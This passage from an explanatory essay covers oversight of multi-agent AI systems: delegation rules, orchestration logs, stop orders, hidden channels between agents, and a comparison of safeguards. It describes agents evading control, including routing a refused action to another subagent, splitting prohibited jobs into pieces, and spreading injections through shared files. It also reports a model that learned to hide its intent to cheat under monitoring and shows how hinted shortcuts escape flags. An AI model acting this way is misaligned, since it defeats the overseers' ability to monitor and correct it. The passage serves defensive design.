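According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This covers the orchestrator that asked a second subagent to change a system file after the first refused. It would also cover an orchestrator that split a prohibited job into harmless-looking pieces for several models, if it knew what the pieces were for.

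OpenAI weakened a different safeguard by changing the section on controlling side effects from a root rule to a user-level default, which a user can explicitly override. The 2025 version of that section counted delegating to a subagent as a side effect. An orchestrator writing in the user's place may therefore be able to turn off some of the worker's precautions. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Models must still treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

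### Records and stop orders

To find out later why the refund went to a gift card, the store needs the orchestrator's message, the exact text that reached the worker, the order record that the worker looked up, and the command that issued the refund. Zhang proposes recording this kind of work as an *orchestration trace*, a graph of events such as creating a subagent, delegating a task, sending a message, using a tool and stopping. Because the graph links these events, an investigator can work backward from the refund to the customer's request. Zhang also published a standard format for these traces and a program that checks whether a trace follows it.

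A developer who uses someone else's model may not be able to record everything. OpenAI explained in the 2025 Spec that it may add system messages without developers' knowledge, and that developers may not receive the model's hidden reasoning. The developer can still log everything it sends and receives, and every action its own software takes. The software should write this log, because a worker model's account of what it did may be wrong.

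Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one. If the store halts the orchestrator but its workers keep running, the refund may still go through. OpenAI's 2025 rules covered this by requiring subagents to respect stop requests and by giving every scope a timer. When the timer ran out, the model had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Cornelißen reports that the 2026 version has a new section on human oversight, under which the model should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page lists as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

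A stop order has to work even if the model ignores it. The store can cancel the worker's access to the refund system, which takes effect whatever the worker does next. It can also hold large refunds for an hour before paying them, so that there is time to cancel them. Training is unlikely to solve this problem soon. Zhang found methods for teaching an orchestrator when to create subagents and whom to delegate to, but none in the collection that explicitly used reinforcement learning to teach it when to stop.

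### Readable messages in an unreadable system

A person can understand every message in a system and still not understand what the system is doing. Suppose the store's orchestrator sends these three instructions on different days:

1. One worker is to mark an account as settled if the customer hasn't complained for 90 days.
2. Another is to delete staff notes from settled accounts, to protect privacy.
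3. A third is to refuse late refunds unless the notes contain a promise from staff.

Each instruction is clear, and a reviewer might well approve it. Together, the instructions result in customers being denied refunds that staff had promised them, because the evidence of those promises is gone. Nobody planned this, and no single message describes it. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to know how the workers' tasks interact, or notice that refunds were falling for no good reason.

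*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of problem in a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August. The risks it lists include communication between agents that drifts beyond what people can follow, and oversight so overloaded that people can't intervene fast enough. People also can't rule out hidden meaning by reading the messages, since agents could in principle coordinate through text that looks ordinary.

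The framework sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. With *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent. With *federated governance*, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

The store can check much more in some of these categories than in others. If it runs all three workers, it can log their messages, compare their instructions and stop them all. If a supplier runs the worker that deletes notes, the store can see what it sent and what came back, but it may not see the supplier's internal messages and can't shut down the supplier's agent. If the store's agent deals with strangers on the internet, the store may not even know who wrote an instruction.

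Reid and colleagues advise organizations to work out which category a system belongs to, decide whether to deploy it, choose controls that fit, and keep supervising it afterward. In a system that one organization controls, the software around a model can require approval before an action. In open environments, one option they consider is tightly restricting what the agent is allowed to do. Other controls require organizations to cooperate, because no single one can put them in place. Reid and colleagues say that standards for agent identity and methods for testing several agents together still need work.

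An identity standard would let the store confirm that a message came from its supplier's agent, but not that the agent was right or that nobody had slipped an instruction into something the agent had read. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. Models' habit of writing to one another in ordinary English is probably one such property.

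### Channels that nobody planned

Supervising the official channel isn't enough if agents can create another one. Suppose the store's workers can't send one another messages but can all edit the same customer records. One worker finds that refunds go through faster when it labels the goods as damaged, and notes this in a record. Other workers read the note and start doing the same.

GPT-Red's self-replicating injections spread in a similar way in OpenAI's simulations, through emails and files that other agents could read. A log of the approved messages between agents would miss these injections, so the store would also need to record every change to a file or customer record and which agent made it.

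Rules about authority wouldn't necessarily keep the workers from using the note about damaged goods. Under OpenAI's ranking, a note that an agent reads in a customer record should have no authority. But if the note explains how to get refunds through faster, the agent can choose to use that information without treating the note as an order. Isolation therefore has to come from limits on what the agents can access, with tests to confirm that the limits work.

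### Why penalizing suspicious text can backfire

Subtracting reward whenever a monitor finds a bad instruction can change what the policy does, but it may instead teach the policy to write less openly about its behavior, because either change lowers the penalty.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. The researchers therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

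This is evidence about reasoning text, not about prompts for another model. The two differ in an important way, because a prompt has to influence its reader. If a policy removes every trace of a shortcut from its prompt, the frozen model may no longer take the shortcut. The policy doesn't have to remove every trace, though, if a hint works nearly as well. The numbers in this example are invented:

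| Prompt | Task score | Chance of being flagged | Average reward with a 0.3 penalty per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a shortcut openly | 0.80 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Hints at the shortcut | 0.75 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Asks for the proper method | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |

Adding the penalty shifts training from favoring the open description, which a reviewer could easily find, to favoring the hint. Training favors the proper method only if the monitor catches the hint more than half the time.

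A developer can avoid this by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. When the monitor flags a prompt, a person can find and fix the flaw in the task or the scoring, or delete the offending lines through prompt sanitization. Some pressure toward concealment may remain, because if a developer keeps discarding flagged policies and training new ones until one passes, that policy may just be harder to catch. This pressure is probably weaker than that of a penalty in the reward, since it comes from selecting among a few finished policies, while a penalty acts on thousands of prompts during training.

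Penalizing the action is usually better than penalizing the wording of the prompt. If a program can detect an unauthorized refund, the reward can count it as a failure however the prompt was phrased. This works only if the program detects such refunds reliably, because training would favor any it missed.

### Comparing the safeguards

The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each safeguard works and on the experiments in earlier sections.

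| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | Extra commands in free text, missing details | A wrong value in a permitted field | Less detailed instructions |
| Limited permissions | Actions outside the job, however persuasive the prompt | Misuse of permitted actions | Legitimate work that gets blocked |
| Review before reuse | Visible problems in a fixed prompt | Effects that the wording doesn't reveal | Staff time, and no new text without another review |
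| Behavioral tests of the pair | Harmful effects of prompts that look fine | Rare failures and untested situations | Many model calls, repeated after every change |

With a fixed format, the orchestrator fills in a form instead of writing a paragraph. The form might have fields for the action, the order number and the refund destination. Software can reject an unknown action and compare the destination with the customer's recorded choice. It can also block the form if a required field is empty, so the orchestrator can't leave out a price the worker needs.

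The loss from restricting messages to a form depends on how much the free text contributes. Written subtasks added little to the Conductor's accuracy outside coding, so developers might lose little by restricting messages in some kinds of work. Forms are less suited to programming, because they can't be designed in advance to cover every constraint in a coding problem. An attacker can also still use any free-text field in the form, such as a comment.

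Limited permissions are the only safeguard of the four that doesn't require anyone to understand the instruction. If the software in the *Masked Erosion* experiments had withheld the other person's login, the optimized prompt's wording wouldn't have mattered. Permissions can't prevent mistakes within the permitted range, such as refunding the wrong item for an acceptable amount. They can also be too tight. As OpenAI noted in the 2025 Spec, users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, so approval protects them very little.

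Reviewing a prompt before reuse works best when it is short and stays the same for months. The reviewer should approve an exact version, and software should refuse to run any other. Otherwise an automatic optimizer could change a line the next day. Reviewers can't predict everything. In Han and Kim's experiments, models broke the JSON-only rule under prompts that still contained it.

Behavioral tests measure what the frozen model does when it receives the policy's prompts. A developer sends the same requests to the frozen model directly and through the policy, then compares the results. Suppose the model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests when it gets them directly, but only 170 when the policy writes the prompts. The developer would not have found this drop by testing either model alone. The tests should also include planted instructions, logins the model could misuse, and questions it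 can't answer, since a prompt can change the model's behavior in one of these cases without changing it in the others.

If a pair makes no serious mistake in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a store that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 100 failures daily. The result also applies only to the pair tested. In *Masked Erosion*, the optimized prompts led to misused logins only after the researchers switched to a weaker model. A developer who replaces the frozen model with a cheaper one therefore has to run the tests again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.
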